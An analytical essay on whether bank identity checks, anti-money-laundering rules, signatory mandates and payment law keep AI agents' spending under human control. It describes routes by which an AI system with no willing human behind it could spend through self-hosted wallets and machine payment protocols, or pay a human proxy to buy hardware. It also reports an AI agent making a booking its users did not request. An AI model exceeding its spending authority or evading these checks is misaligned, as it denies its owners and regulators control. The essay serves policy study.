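# Human signatory rules, know-your-customer checks and anti-money-laundering law as limits on AI spending

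## The checks between a decision to spend and a payment

Payment controls are the rules and routines that determine who may hold money, who may spend it and which payments go through. Some are set by law. Anti-money-laundering (AML) law requires banks and other financial firms to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspected crime. Firms identify customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, both at the start and over time. Companies add their own controls by naming the people who may sign for them and requiring someone to approve purchases. Nearly all of these controls date from a time when the concern was criminals, careless staff and dishonest managers.

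An AI agent, software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, can choose a product, pick a seller and pay. AI-directed spending is spending in which an AI system chooses what to buy, from whom or for how much, whoever's name is on the account. One reply to worries about such spending is that these checks keep it close to human control, because banks deal only with people and companies they have identified, and only authorised humans can commit a company's money. Whether that is true depends on what each check examines and who can switch it off.

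### One order, start to finish

A hypothetical company has one human owner, one bank account and an AI agent. The agent places 400 orders a month averaging $5,000, for a total of $2 million. One of those orders is for $5,000 of cloud computing.

The bank made its first check when the owner opened the account, before the AI agent bought anything. It confirmed that the company exists and identified its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Statute requires this check, so the company can't opt out. But the bank checks the account rather than each order, so between its periodic reviews, hundreds of orders go through without anyone asking again who is behind them.

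After the AI agent picks a supplier, the order waits for somebody's approval if the company has a purchasing policy. This is the only step where a person is supposed to ask whether the purchase is a good idea. A small private company sets its own policy, whereas listed companies and public bodies have legal duties about internal controls. A lender may also write approval rules into a loan, but a sole owner with no such lender can raise the approval threshold or drop the policy without asking anyone.

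Placing the order usually commits the company, because agency law, which governs when one party's acts bind another (the principal), lets the supplier hold the company to it. The bank doesn't see the transaction until a payment reaches it, and by then the company already owes the money. If the bank refuses to pay, the company still owes the supplier.

To make a payment, the company instructs its bank through an authorised signatory, a person whose instructions the bank may treat as the company's own. The bank acts within a mandate, a recorded permission to pay or sign within stated limits. These arrangements rest mainly on the contract between bank and company, and the company supplies the names and much of the detail. In the UK and the EU, the law also requires payment firms to authenticate the user with at least two independent elements, drawn from something the user knows, something the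 user has and something the user is. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that an AI agent can't enter a PIN or offer a fingerprint in the ordinary sense. One workaround is a token, limited in time and scope, that serves as proof the user authenticated earlier, so the purchase can happen some time after the human's act.

The last check is transaction monitoring, in which the bank screens payments for patterns linked to crime or sanctions. Statute requires this too. Banks generally screen against sanctions lists before they release the money and do much of the other monitoring afterwards. This screening is not designed to catch a lawful $5,000 purchase that the owner would have thought foolish. Fraud detection can flag an AI agent's payments, however, because many systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, as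 they do from a hijacked account. Freshfields notes that an AI agent can legitimately produce this pattern in seconds. Its briefing recommends building fraud systems that recognise an AI agent acting within its permissions, which would reduce these alerts.

Finally the payment settles. The company may still be able to dispute a card payment. A bank transfer is much harder to get back.

The owner can't waive the identity check or the monitoring, but can loosen the mandate and remove purchase approval, the two controls that apply most directly to individual orders.

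### What AI agents already buy

AI agents spend real money, mostly in small amounts and mostly with a human approving the payment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a personal AI agent called Dots in September 2026. Dots pays through a wallet. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network issues a substitute card number for it, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. On December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). Those in the US can let it buy through the wallet, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

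Bank pilots have been smaller still. Danske Bank and Mastercard completed Denmark's first payment by an AI agent, for a coffee tasting, with the cardholder's explicit approval (The Paypers, *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment*). In Britain, an AI agent set up a donor's monthly gift to the food-bank charity Trussell, and the largest amount on offer was £20. GoCardless' *How we collected the UK’s first agentic account-to-account payment with Trussell* (2026) presents this as proof that the method works. It does prove that, but it shows little about scale.

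Sellers' own counts are the best evidence of how much consumers buy through AI agents, and the counts are small. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber's finance chief told analysts AI agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million. Agent purchases may be more common in retail. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) cites a Salesforce figure that 8 percent of US shoppers use AI agents for purchases. It also describes a Reuters test in which Muse, Meta's AI agent, got a $200 budget for gifts. Muse asked for approval before completing purchases, but retailers' own bot-blocking software, rather than any bank or regulator, still stopped some of them.

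x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web service in cryptocurrency as part of the request, without a person pressing a button to approve each purchase. A developer puts money in the AI agent's wallet, and the agent spends it as it works. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on a single blockchain, Base, over 87% of them for less than 10 cents.

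That count is almost useless as a measure of AI spending. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million settlements on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. They found that 21% were fictitious (a wallet paying itself, or money going round a closed loop) and that another 64% never left a cluster of linked wallets. The firms that relay the payments also cover the network fees, so anyone can inflate the count at almost no cost. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, tried to determine which payers are AI agents, which is harder because a scheduled script leaves the same record. Hodge removed self-payments and other suspect flows from $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains, and estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million looks like spending by AI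 agents.

The top of that range is about $1.9 million since May 2025, which is less than the example company would spend in a month. Hodge concedes that the test may miss AI agents that repeatedly pay one service, so the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be much higher for the example company's spending to look ordinary.

The example is closer to what firms are now offering to businesses. IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses* describes a version of Muse that manages a small firm's cash flow and inventory. In a Singapore pilot covered in The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, an AI agent bought digital services within parameters the business had set. OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy extra computing for themselves within limits set by the user, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*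 (2026). OpenAI also expects wallet users to eventually approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period, which would mean that people decide what to permit instead of deciding on each purchase.

### Who stands behind the AI agent

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, sorts the agents by how much they do with money unaided. At level 0 the software advises and humans act. At level 1 it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and humans approve exceptions. At level 2 it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3 humans set high-level goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions.

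The scale is useful, but it leaves out who the humans are and what they want. Payment controls depend on both, so we need to distinguish three situations.

- **A supervised firm.** The AI agent works among people whose jobs include checking it, such as a budget holder, a finance department or an auditor. If it buys something stupid, somebody other than the person who deployed it may well object.
- **An owner who lets the AI agent run the business.** This is the example company. Every legal power sits with one person, who has deceived nobody and would rather not read 400 orders a month.
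- **No willing human.** The person who launched the AI system has walked away from it, or it is spending against the wishes of whoever is named on the account. Even level 3 doesn't describe this, because it still assumes humans who set the goals.

It is easy to misapply evidence about one of these cases to another. For example, a bank would turn away an applicant with no human behind it, which is good evidence about ownerless AI systems but almost none about an AI system whose owner shows a passport and signs every form truthfully.

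### Five meanings of "limit"

"The banks would limit it" can mean at least five things.

Some controls *prevent* a payment unless a condition is met. In ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the payment token is issued only after the user approves with a fingerprint. If a control instead relies on the AI agent to ask first, it is only as reliable as the agent. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports that Meta employees told the company Muse had taken actions they didn't request.

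A control may *cap* spending. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* ties each single-use payment token to a maximum amount and an expiry. But caps on single orders do little to limit total spending. If each of the example company's orders were $5,000, a $10,000 cap per order would stop none of them, and the company would still spend $2 million a month. A wallet funded in advance is a firmer cap until someone adds money to it. Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of qualifying active x402 wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Commercial pressure can also raise caps. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that demand for Muse was so high that Meta's chief executive had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

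*Delaying* a payment means holding it long enough for a person to object, which helps only if someone checks it during that time. x402 has no such interval. The AI agent signs the payment and a relaying firm broadcasts it, which, by Hodge's account, leaves no point at which to hold the payment or queue it for review.

*Tracing* a payment means letting it through and recording who made it. The product in the Singapore pilot creates an auditable record of each transaction and lets merchants identify the business behind the AI agent. This helps an investigator or a court afterwards and may make a nervous owner more careful, but an owner who is happy with the purchases has no reason to mind being traced.

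A control may also *reverse* a payment, or at least compensate for it, but it can be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that misunderstands its user and buys a more expensive product. The user may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant call it valid. UK rules already make payment firms reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost up to £85,000, and Freshfields suggests regulators might treat fraud involving AI agents in the same way. That would shift losses from customers to payment firms, but it would not affect a purchase that the AI agent made within its permissions and the owner never complained about.

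### The argument in six premises

The claim that these controls would keep AI-directed spending in human hands needs all of the following, or something close to them.

1. Only identified persons can hold money. (Cash is an obvious exception. So is a self-hosted wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever holds its keys, with no firm keeping an account.)
2. Only authorised humans can commit that money.
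3. The human whose name is on the account or the company is the one in control, and is not a nominee, someone who appears as owner, director or account holder but acts for someone else.
4. Someone examines a purchase before it is made, and could refuse it. A rubber-stamp approval, given without an examination that could have led to refusal, doesn't count.
5. Misuse would look suspicious, and the bank would stop it.
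6. A human who keeps the legal power to stop the spending will use it.

The premises depend on one another. If the named human isn't in control, identification and signing rules produce little more than a name on a form. If nobody examines purchases, the remaining check is monitoring, which is designed to detect crime and will let through a great deal of lawful spending that no human chose.

If the other premises fail, the sixth is the fallback, because the owner can still revoke the mandate or close the account. It seems fair to rely on this in a supervised firm. It is much less clear that an owner whose income comes from the AI agent would use this power, because doing so could end that income.

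## Who counts as the customer

A bank account always belongs to somebody, and the bank has to find out who. The first premise, that only identified persons can hold money, is therefore nearly true of money in a bank. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a bank can know exactly whose money it holds without knowing who or what is choosing the purchases.

### What a bank has to establish

National rules on customer checks mostly follow Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations are the global AML standard. A financial firm must identify its customer and verify the identity using "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources", as quoted in FATF's 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. The firm must also identify the beneficial owner, understand what the customer wants the account for, and monitor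 the account once it is open. If somebody acts for the customer, the firm must check who that person is and whether they are authorized to do so.

*§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a human being. Within a reasonable time after the account opens, the bank must verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. For a human, a passport or driving licence will usually do. For a company, the bank can rely on documents showing that it exists, such as certified articles of incorporation.

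Those papers may contain little about the people behind the company, so a second rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires the bank to identify them by two tests. The ownership test covers every individual who holds at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly. The control test covers one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as its chief executive.

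A person's indirect holdings count together toward ownership. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, gives an example in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026). A woman who holds 20% of a company through one firm and 16⅔% through another counts as a 36⅔% owner. The bank collects between one and five names, because at most four people can each own 25%, and the control test requires one name even when nobody does. This rule does not cover listed companies or regulated financial firms, and nonprofits have to meet only the control test.

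The bank then checks that the people on the list are who they claim to be, but it doesn't have to check that they own or run the company. It may take the company's word on that unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. FinCEN states that a bank need not investigate the ownership structure. FinCEN also tells companies not to list nominees, but it makes the company responsible for complying, and a bank with no ownership register to compare against may have little means of spotting one.

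The EU's new AML regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, is broadly similar. It also sets the ownership threshold at 25% and adds people who control a company by other means. If a firm can't find any beneficial owner, it records the senior managers instead. Like FATF's standard, the regulation requires firms to identify anyone who acts for the customer and to confirm their authority.

The US is looser on this last point. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, says a bank has to seek information about signatories only when it can't verify the company's identity through documents or its other methods. Banks record signatories anyway because they need them for the account mandate, not because the identification rule requires it.

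### What changed in 2026

FinCEN loosened the US rules in February 2026. Until then, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened a new account. Now it has to do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures require a check. Periodic reviews don't require the bank to recheck ownership either, unless it has a specific concern. If the example company's owner opened a second account at the same bank for the AI agent to spend from, the bank could open it without identifying the owner again.

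In November FinCEN proposed making this permanent. The proposal would keep both the ownership test and the control test, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*. Banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, a tax number for people who can't get a Social Security number, as a beneficial owner's identifying number. They could ask about immigration status when other risk indicators warrant it. Comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), and in the meantime the 2016 rule applies with the February relief.

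The proposal carries out part of a May executive order, which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a push to strengthen customer checks, with particular concern about foreign consular identity cards. So the US is becoming stricter about which identity documents people can show, but more relaxed about how often banks must check. Neither the order nor the proposal covers software that spends an identified customer's money.

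### The example company applies for an account

Suppose the example company applies to a US bank and hides nothing. The bank's file would contain roughly this:

- the company's name, place of business and taxpayer number, with its articles of incorporation
- the owner under the ownership test, at 100%
- the owner again under the control test, as managing member
- a description of the business, with about 400 payments a month to suppliers

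Every entry is true. Only the control test might raise doubt, because the AI agent picks the suppliers and the owner doesn't read the orders. FinCEN expects the control person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation operates and has access to information about its daily business. The owner is responsible for the company and could read the orders at any time. The guidance requires access but doesn't address whether the person uses it.

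The company couldn't list the AI agent even if the owner wanted to, because the rule covers only individuals and software isn't one. The agent might otherwise qualify, since the rule extends beyond the usual job titles to anyone who regularly performs similar functions, which fairly describes what the agent does.

These rules come closest to addressing the spending itself when they require the bank to understand the nature and purpose of the customer relationship. This gives the bank a picture of normal activity to compare later payments with. If the bank knows that the company buys cloud computing, it will see a cloud computing bill as normal, whether a person or an AI chose the provider.

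FinCEN lets banks adopt procedures stricter than the minimum and collect further information, such as expected account activity. A bank could therefore add a question about AI agents to its application form and turn away companies that answer yes. That would be the bank's own policy, and another bank could decide differently.

Gong (2026) observes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can't simply become a counterparty in traditional finance, because it would first have to pass account opening, KYC and AML screening. An AI system applying for an account in its own name has no date of birth or taxpayer number to give, and the US definition of a customer would also block it. The FFIEC explains that when one person opens an account on behalf of another, the second person is the customer. When the account is for a body that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, the customer is the individual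 who opens it. If a bank extended the civic-club provision to an AI system, it would record the human who opened the account as the customer.

So the rules keep an AI system from being the customer, but not from directing a customer's money. This still helps, because a court or tax authority has someone to pursue, and an AI system that no human will vouch for can't honestly open an account. But the bank identifies the owner when the account is opened. If the owner paid close attention in 2026 and had lost interest by 2027, the name on file would still be correct, and without some warning sign the bank would have no duty to ask again who owns or runs the company.

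### False identities

An AI system might also get an account dishonestly, by posing as a human or helping one human pose as another. FATF reports that criminals in one jurisdiction opened bank accounts with synthetic identities that combined victims' and suspects' details, and that deepfakes got past customer checks. It drew on cases from national authorities, many of them shared at a roundtable in June 2025. These cases are good evidence that the checks sometimes fail, but they don't measure how often.

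Humans ran the schemes in those cases. FATF discusses AI agents that launder money with minimal human oversight only as a potential risk. Authorities and banks are responding with stronger checks that the face on camera belongs to a live person, and some describe the contest as an arms race.

This exception doesn't support strong conclusions in either direction. A bank that discovers a false identity has grounds to close the account, and US rules require it to have a procedure for deciding when to do so. An AI system with no willing human behind it might need a false identity to open an account, but the owner of the example company has a real passport and no reason to use a false identity.

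### Wallets that no firm keeps

Setting up a self-hosted wallet involves no customer check, because no firm is there to carry one out. The user's software generates a private key, a string of characters that works like a password, and uses it to produce an address on a blockchain.

Software can hold a key just as a person can. According to Mao and colleagues, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, can give a language model direct control of the keys. Gong expects AI agents to start trading with one another in this setting rather than in regulated finance, because the technical means already exist there. He adds that their availability doesn't make the setting safer.

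Such purchases are usually made with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, most often against a national currency such as the dollar. The US is bringing stablecoin issuers under AML law through the GENIUS Act of 2025, and in June 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed the customer identification rules. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) would require issuers to identify the customers they deal with directly. Many issuers deal directly with only a few large firms, often crypto exchanges, which pass the coins on to everybody else.

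The proposed duty would not apply to a transaction that involves the issuer only through its smart contract, the blockchain program that records who holds what. FinCEN's examples include an individual who sends stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet to a vendor to buy goods, so the regulators left out this kind of purchase deliberately. The customer identification rule was still a proposal in November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

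Machine payment protocols make these wallets convenient for software. In x402, an AI agent requests something, such as data, from a web server. The server replies with the standard web code for "payment required" and instructions that software can read. The AI agent pays and repeats the request, and the server delivers. The two sides need no prior billing relationship. In the basic exchange, the seller has to know that the payment is good but not who made it.

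The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, works in a similar way and adds a receipt. It also allows running tabs, in which the AI agent puts money in escrow and signs a series of small vouchers as it uses the service. This avoids recording every fraction-of-a-cent payment on the blockchain. Mao and colleagues judged the protocol the most mature of those they compared as of early 2026. They also describe it as independent of any one payment method. If the money comes from a card or a bank account, a financial firm has an identified customer. The gap arises when the money comes from a self-hosted wallet, whichever protocol the AI agent uses.

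### How much governments can see

FATF surveyed jurisdictions for a July 2026 update on crypto rules. 21 Analytics' *2026 FATF Targeted Update Summarised* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software to crypto firms, reports that 58 of 66 respondents consider person-to-person crypto transfers a high risk for money laundering or the financing of terrorism or weapons. Only 31 of 133 collected enough market data to assess the scale of these transfers, so many of the governments that rate the risk as high probably don't know how large it is. Their concern is also crime, so the figures are almost no evidence about AI-directed spending.

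A related gap is decentralised finance (DeFi), which consists of exchanges, lending and other financial services that run as programs on a blockchain. FATF (2026) reports that 132 of 143 jurisdictions have not implemented its standards for the DeFi services those standards cover, and that only two of 142 have licensed or registered such a service. The value held in DeFi rose from about $47 billion in May 2023 to about $87 billion in May 2026.

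Part of this is a failure to apply existing rules. FATF's standards cover a DeFi service if a person or company has control or sufficient influence over it, and FATF finds that this is often the case even when the service calls itself decentralised. For example, someone may hold most of the votes or be able to change the program. A regulator can treat that person or company as a financial firm that must identify its customers. The top 20 services account for more than 70% of activity, so regulators could make a difference without pursuing thousands of them. This approach doesn't work for a service that nobody controls, or for a direct payment between self-hosted wallets.

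### Where identity comes back

Most money in self-hosted wallets presumably began as money in a bank. To fund an AI agent's wallet, a developer typically buys stablecoins from an exchange. A regulated exchange has to identify the developer, as well as anyone who later exchanges the coins for dollars. These checks limit an AI system that depends on its owner for funds. They are weaker against one that earns stablecoins by selling services and spends them on other services, because that money need never pass through a bank or an exchange. Some offshore exchanges also compete by keeping their KYC standards low, according to 21 Analytics.

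Issuers can also freeze coins. The GENIUS Act takes effect on January 18, 2027, and requires issuers to have the technical ability to freeze or seize illicit tokens, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule*. An issuer can freeze an address without knowing who holds the key, so this power would work against an AI system with no human behind it. Freezes have already provoked a reaction. After one issuer froze more than $29 million linked to suspected illicit activity, a Cambodian financial conglomerate launched its own stablecoin. FATF also sees a trend of criminal groups issuing coins that they advertise as resistant to freezing.

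The Act's freezing power, however, is aimed at illicit funds, and the authorities must use it through lawful orders. If an AI agent buys a lawful dataset with lawfully earned coins, nobody has grounds to seek a freezing order.

The remaining check comes from the seller. Someone who sells weather data for a tenth of a cent has no reason to care who is buying. A landlord or an electricity company does, because it needs somebody to bill and, if necessary, to sue. An AI system can't fill that role because it isn't a legal person, but a company that an AI system manages might.

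### What the money can buy

An AI system could already buy many small digital services, such as data feeds, software tools and computing by the request, without any financial firm knowing who was paying. The protocols were built for this market. Larger purchases are harder. Ling and colleagues' figures for x402 payments on Base give an average of about 32 cents, so the example company would need more than six million payments of that size a month to spend its $2 million. The average is crude, since most of those payments were fictitious or stayed among linked wallets, but the company's typical order of $5,000 is more than 15,000 times larger.

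Stablecoins can be used for a $5,000 payment. If a cloud provider accepted them, the example company could pay its bill from a self-hosted wallet and the bank would never see it. The provider would probably still want an account in the company's name. Large purchases remain within reach of identity checks mainly because sellers of expensive things want to know their buyers, and sellers can change their policies faster than legislators can change the law.

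Large amounts of computing hardware, and the building and power needed to run it, come from sellers of this kind. An AI system with no willing human behind it would struggle to buy these directly. It could more easily pay a person to buy them, and that person could show the bank a genuine passport.

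## Who may sign, and how that authority passes to software

Once a bank has identified a customer, it needs to know whose instructions to follow, because a company can't give instructions by itself. The second premise, that an authorised human must give them, is false for most of what the example company buys, at least in the US. A human has to grant the authority at some point, but software can then use it for months with nobody present.

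### Three ways to commit a company

Under agency law, one person's act can commit another in three main ways.

Someone has *actual authority* when the principal has told them, in words or by conduct, that they may act on its behalf. If the owner of the example company asks an office manager to buy $5,000 of cloud computing and the manager does, the company must pay for it.

*Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. Suppose a company's manager has the title "head of purchasing" and the company has paid for the manager's last ten orders. The owner then privately tells the manager to stop buying. A supplier who hasn't heard about this can still hold the company to an eleventh order.

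*Ratification* is approval given after the event. If a bookkeeper with no power to buy anything orders a server, and the owner finds out but keeps and uses it, the owner has adopted the purchase. The company then owes the price as if the bookkeeper had been allowed to order it. Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, but a principal who knows they haven't looked and goes ahead anyway generally can't plead ignorance later. An owner who keeps using computing bought for the company without reading the orders is in roughly that position.

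### What a signing limit binds

A board resolution is a recorded decision of a company's directors. It can name the people who may sign contracts or operate the bank account, and set the amounts they may commit. This gives those people actual authority. The bank mandate passes the relevant details to the bank, such as the names, the amounts, and whether a payment needs one signature or two. In a company with a single owner, the same person may decide the limits, sign the resolution and be the only signatory on the mandate.

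Suppose a finance manager with a $10,000 signing limit signs a contract for $15,000. The supplier can usually still collect the $15,000 if it had good reason to think a finance manager could sign, but not if it knew about the limit. Either way, the manager has broken a duty to the company, which can dismiss the manager or perhaps sue.

The bank knows the limit because it is in the mandate. In the US, that knowledge matters legally under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. New York's version of the main rule, set out in New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), requires a bank that wants to hold a customer to an unauthorised payment to prove, among other things, that it followed the customer's recorded instructions restricting such payments. The bank may disregard an instruction that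 conflicts with its agreement with the customer or arrives too late for it to act. Since June 3, 2026, New York's wording has referred to agreements and instructions "evidenced by a record", which more clearly includes electronic ones.

The effect of a company's spending limit depends heavily on where the company puts it. A bank that receives a $10,000 cap from the owner has a strong reason to enforce it. But if the owner only types the cap into the AI agent's instructions, neither the bank nor the supplier sees it. If the agent then misreads the cap and orders $15,000 of computing, the company will probably owe the money.

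### Contracts with nobody present

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for deals that the parties have agreed to conduct electronically. Section 14 allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. That definition covers a vending system and probably an AI agent.

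Forty-nine states have adopted the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one example of the wording in force. New York is the exception, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks. The paper describes the federal E-SIGN Act as similar to the Act in many respects.

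The drafters had ordinary stock control in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its information falls within certain parameters. The supplier's computer checks the order against its own parameters, confirms it and processes the shipment. In their official comments, the drafters treat each machine as a tool of the company that uses it, so the machine's act counts as the company's act. They reject the objection that no human intended the purchase, because they think the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

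Software therefore doesn't need to be a legal agent, which would require it to be a person. Its lack of agent status probably makes AI-directed spending easier. A company can sometimes escape a contract made by an employee by showing that the employee had no authority and that the supplier had no good reason to think otherwise. This is harder to show for a machine that the company itself set up to place orders.

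A company might reasonably argue, however, that the rule no longer fits its AI agent, which compares suppliers and changes its plans. The drafters justified the rule partly by saying that a tool has no will of its own, and they had in mind software that could only follow its preset programming. They foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to adapt the definition.

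But for this argument to succeed, a court would have to leave an innocent supplier unpaid because the customer's own system was too sophisticated. Courts and tribunals have been reluctant to accept that kind of excuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. That case is only suggestive, because it was a small claim about what the chatbot had told a customer, not about a purchase. Even if a court did decide that an AI agent was more like an employee than a tool, the company would often still owe the money through apparent authority or ratification.

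Mistake is a more promising ground for cancelling a purchase, though mainly for consumers. The Act covers an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with *somebody else's* electronic agent, for example by typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website that has no confirmation screen. The buyer must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore seems to read the Act too broadly when it says individuals can cancel purchases by AI agents that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

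If the electronic agent itself makes the error, the drafters leave the matter mostly to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. That law mainly helps a buyer when the seller knew or should have known about the mistake, so it might cover a one-owner company's order for 100,000 servers but would not cover an unwise $5,000 order.

### Payments that count as the customer's own

The Act leaves payment orders to other laws. For a business in the US, the main one is Article 4A, which gives the bank two ways to treat a payment order as the customer's. The bank can show that the customer authorised the order or is responsible for it under agency law. Or it can show that the order passed a security procedure the bank and customer had agreed on, in which case the order is generally effective "whether or not authorized".

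The second way applies only if the bank acted in good faith and the procedure is commercially reasonable. To decide what is reasonable, a court looks at the customer's wishes, the procedures that similar banks and customers use, the alternatives that the bank offered, and the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. The example company usually sends 400 orders a month, so a procedure that lets software send them may look reasonable.

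The law also lets a customer choose weaker protection. If the customer refuses a procedure the bank offers that is reasonable for that customer, and picks another, the chosen procedure also counts as reasonable, provided the customer has first agreed in a record to accept any payment that passes it. These rules divide losses between a bank and its customer, and they do not require a person to look at the payment.

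Consumers have more protection against thieves, but not much against misuse by someone they authorised. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from personal accounts, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it. The limit doesn't apply to transfers made by someone to whom the consumer gave a card or code. The official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, gives family members and co-workers as examples. If a man lends his sister a debit card for $50 of groceries and she spends $400, he is liable for all $400, and for anything else she spends until he tells the bank that she no longer has permission.

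Sources disagree about whether this rule applies to AI agents. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, says that people who let another person or an AI use their credentials are responsible for the results, unless the bank knew they had withdrawn permission or didn't follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, and asks whether a consumer who connects an AI agent to a bank account has given anyone an "access device".

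The text gives some grounds for doubt, because it defines a person as a human being or an organisation and doesn't mention software, so the sister clearly qualifies but the AI agent may not. This probably doesn't help the consumer much, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. If software can't be that person, a court could decide that the consumer made the transfer with a tool, or that the company running the AI agent made it with credentials the consumer had supplied. The consumer bears the loss in either case. The answer might be different if a fraudster had hijacked the AI agent.

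Credit cards fall under a slightly different rule, Regulation Z, which treats a purchase as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. This arguably covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some users to falsely claim one of these problems when they simply regret a purchase, and says the merchant would bear the loss in practice.

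Banks could put a human back into the process. Goodwin points out that they can restrict or forbid the use of their payment credentials by AI agents.

The US rules may also change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint fast-track review with the American Law Institute of how Article 4A and two related articles divide losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. Because the review is about fraud, it may have little effect on payments that a company's own AI agent makes within its mandate.

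### Authentication in Europe

EU law comes closer to requiring a human at the moment of payment, because payment firms must authenticate the user with two independent elements.

But the rule has exceptions. Under the current technical standards, payment firms may skip authentication for some remote payments of up to €30, within cumulative limits. They may also skip it for repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, for payees on the customer's list of trusted recipients, and for businesses that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the national regulator is satisfied that these systems are as secure as the normal method. The corporate exception is probably the most important for AI-directed spending by companies, since it has no fixed cap on the amount.

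A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a monthly subscription payment, can also go through without fresh authentication if the customer approved the arrangement at the outset. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, concludes that an AI agent's purchases don't qualify under the Council's text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation (PSR), even though the customer is absent in both cases. The customer asked for the purchase, so the merchant didn't initiate it. The customer can still give a standing mandate directly to the merchant.

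For a company like the one in the example, this distinction would limit the AI agent's choice of seller. The owner could approve one cloud provider in advance and let it collect payment every month. The same exception would not cover payments by an AI agent that picks a new provider for each order. Those payments would have to fit another exception, or somebody would have to authenticate them.

The PSR is not yet law. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee has approved it by 45 votes to two, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, and the full Parliament is due to vote around December 14, 2026. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be around the end of 2028 if it is published in the first quarter of 2027. The existing rules and exceptions apply until then.

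### Acts that still need a human

Some legal acts do require a person, most clearly a signature before a notary. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* allows notaries to sign electronically but leaves their other duties in place. In the drafters' example, the notary is in the room with the buyer and checks the buyer's identity. Most US states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, which still requires a human on the call. An affidavit requires someone who can swear an oath. The chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company must personally certify its financial reports.

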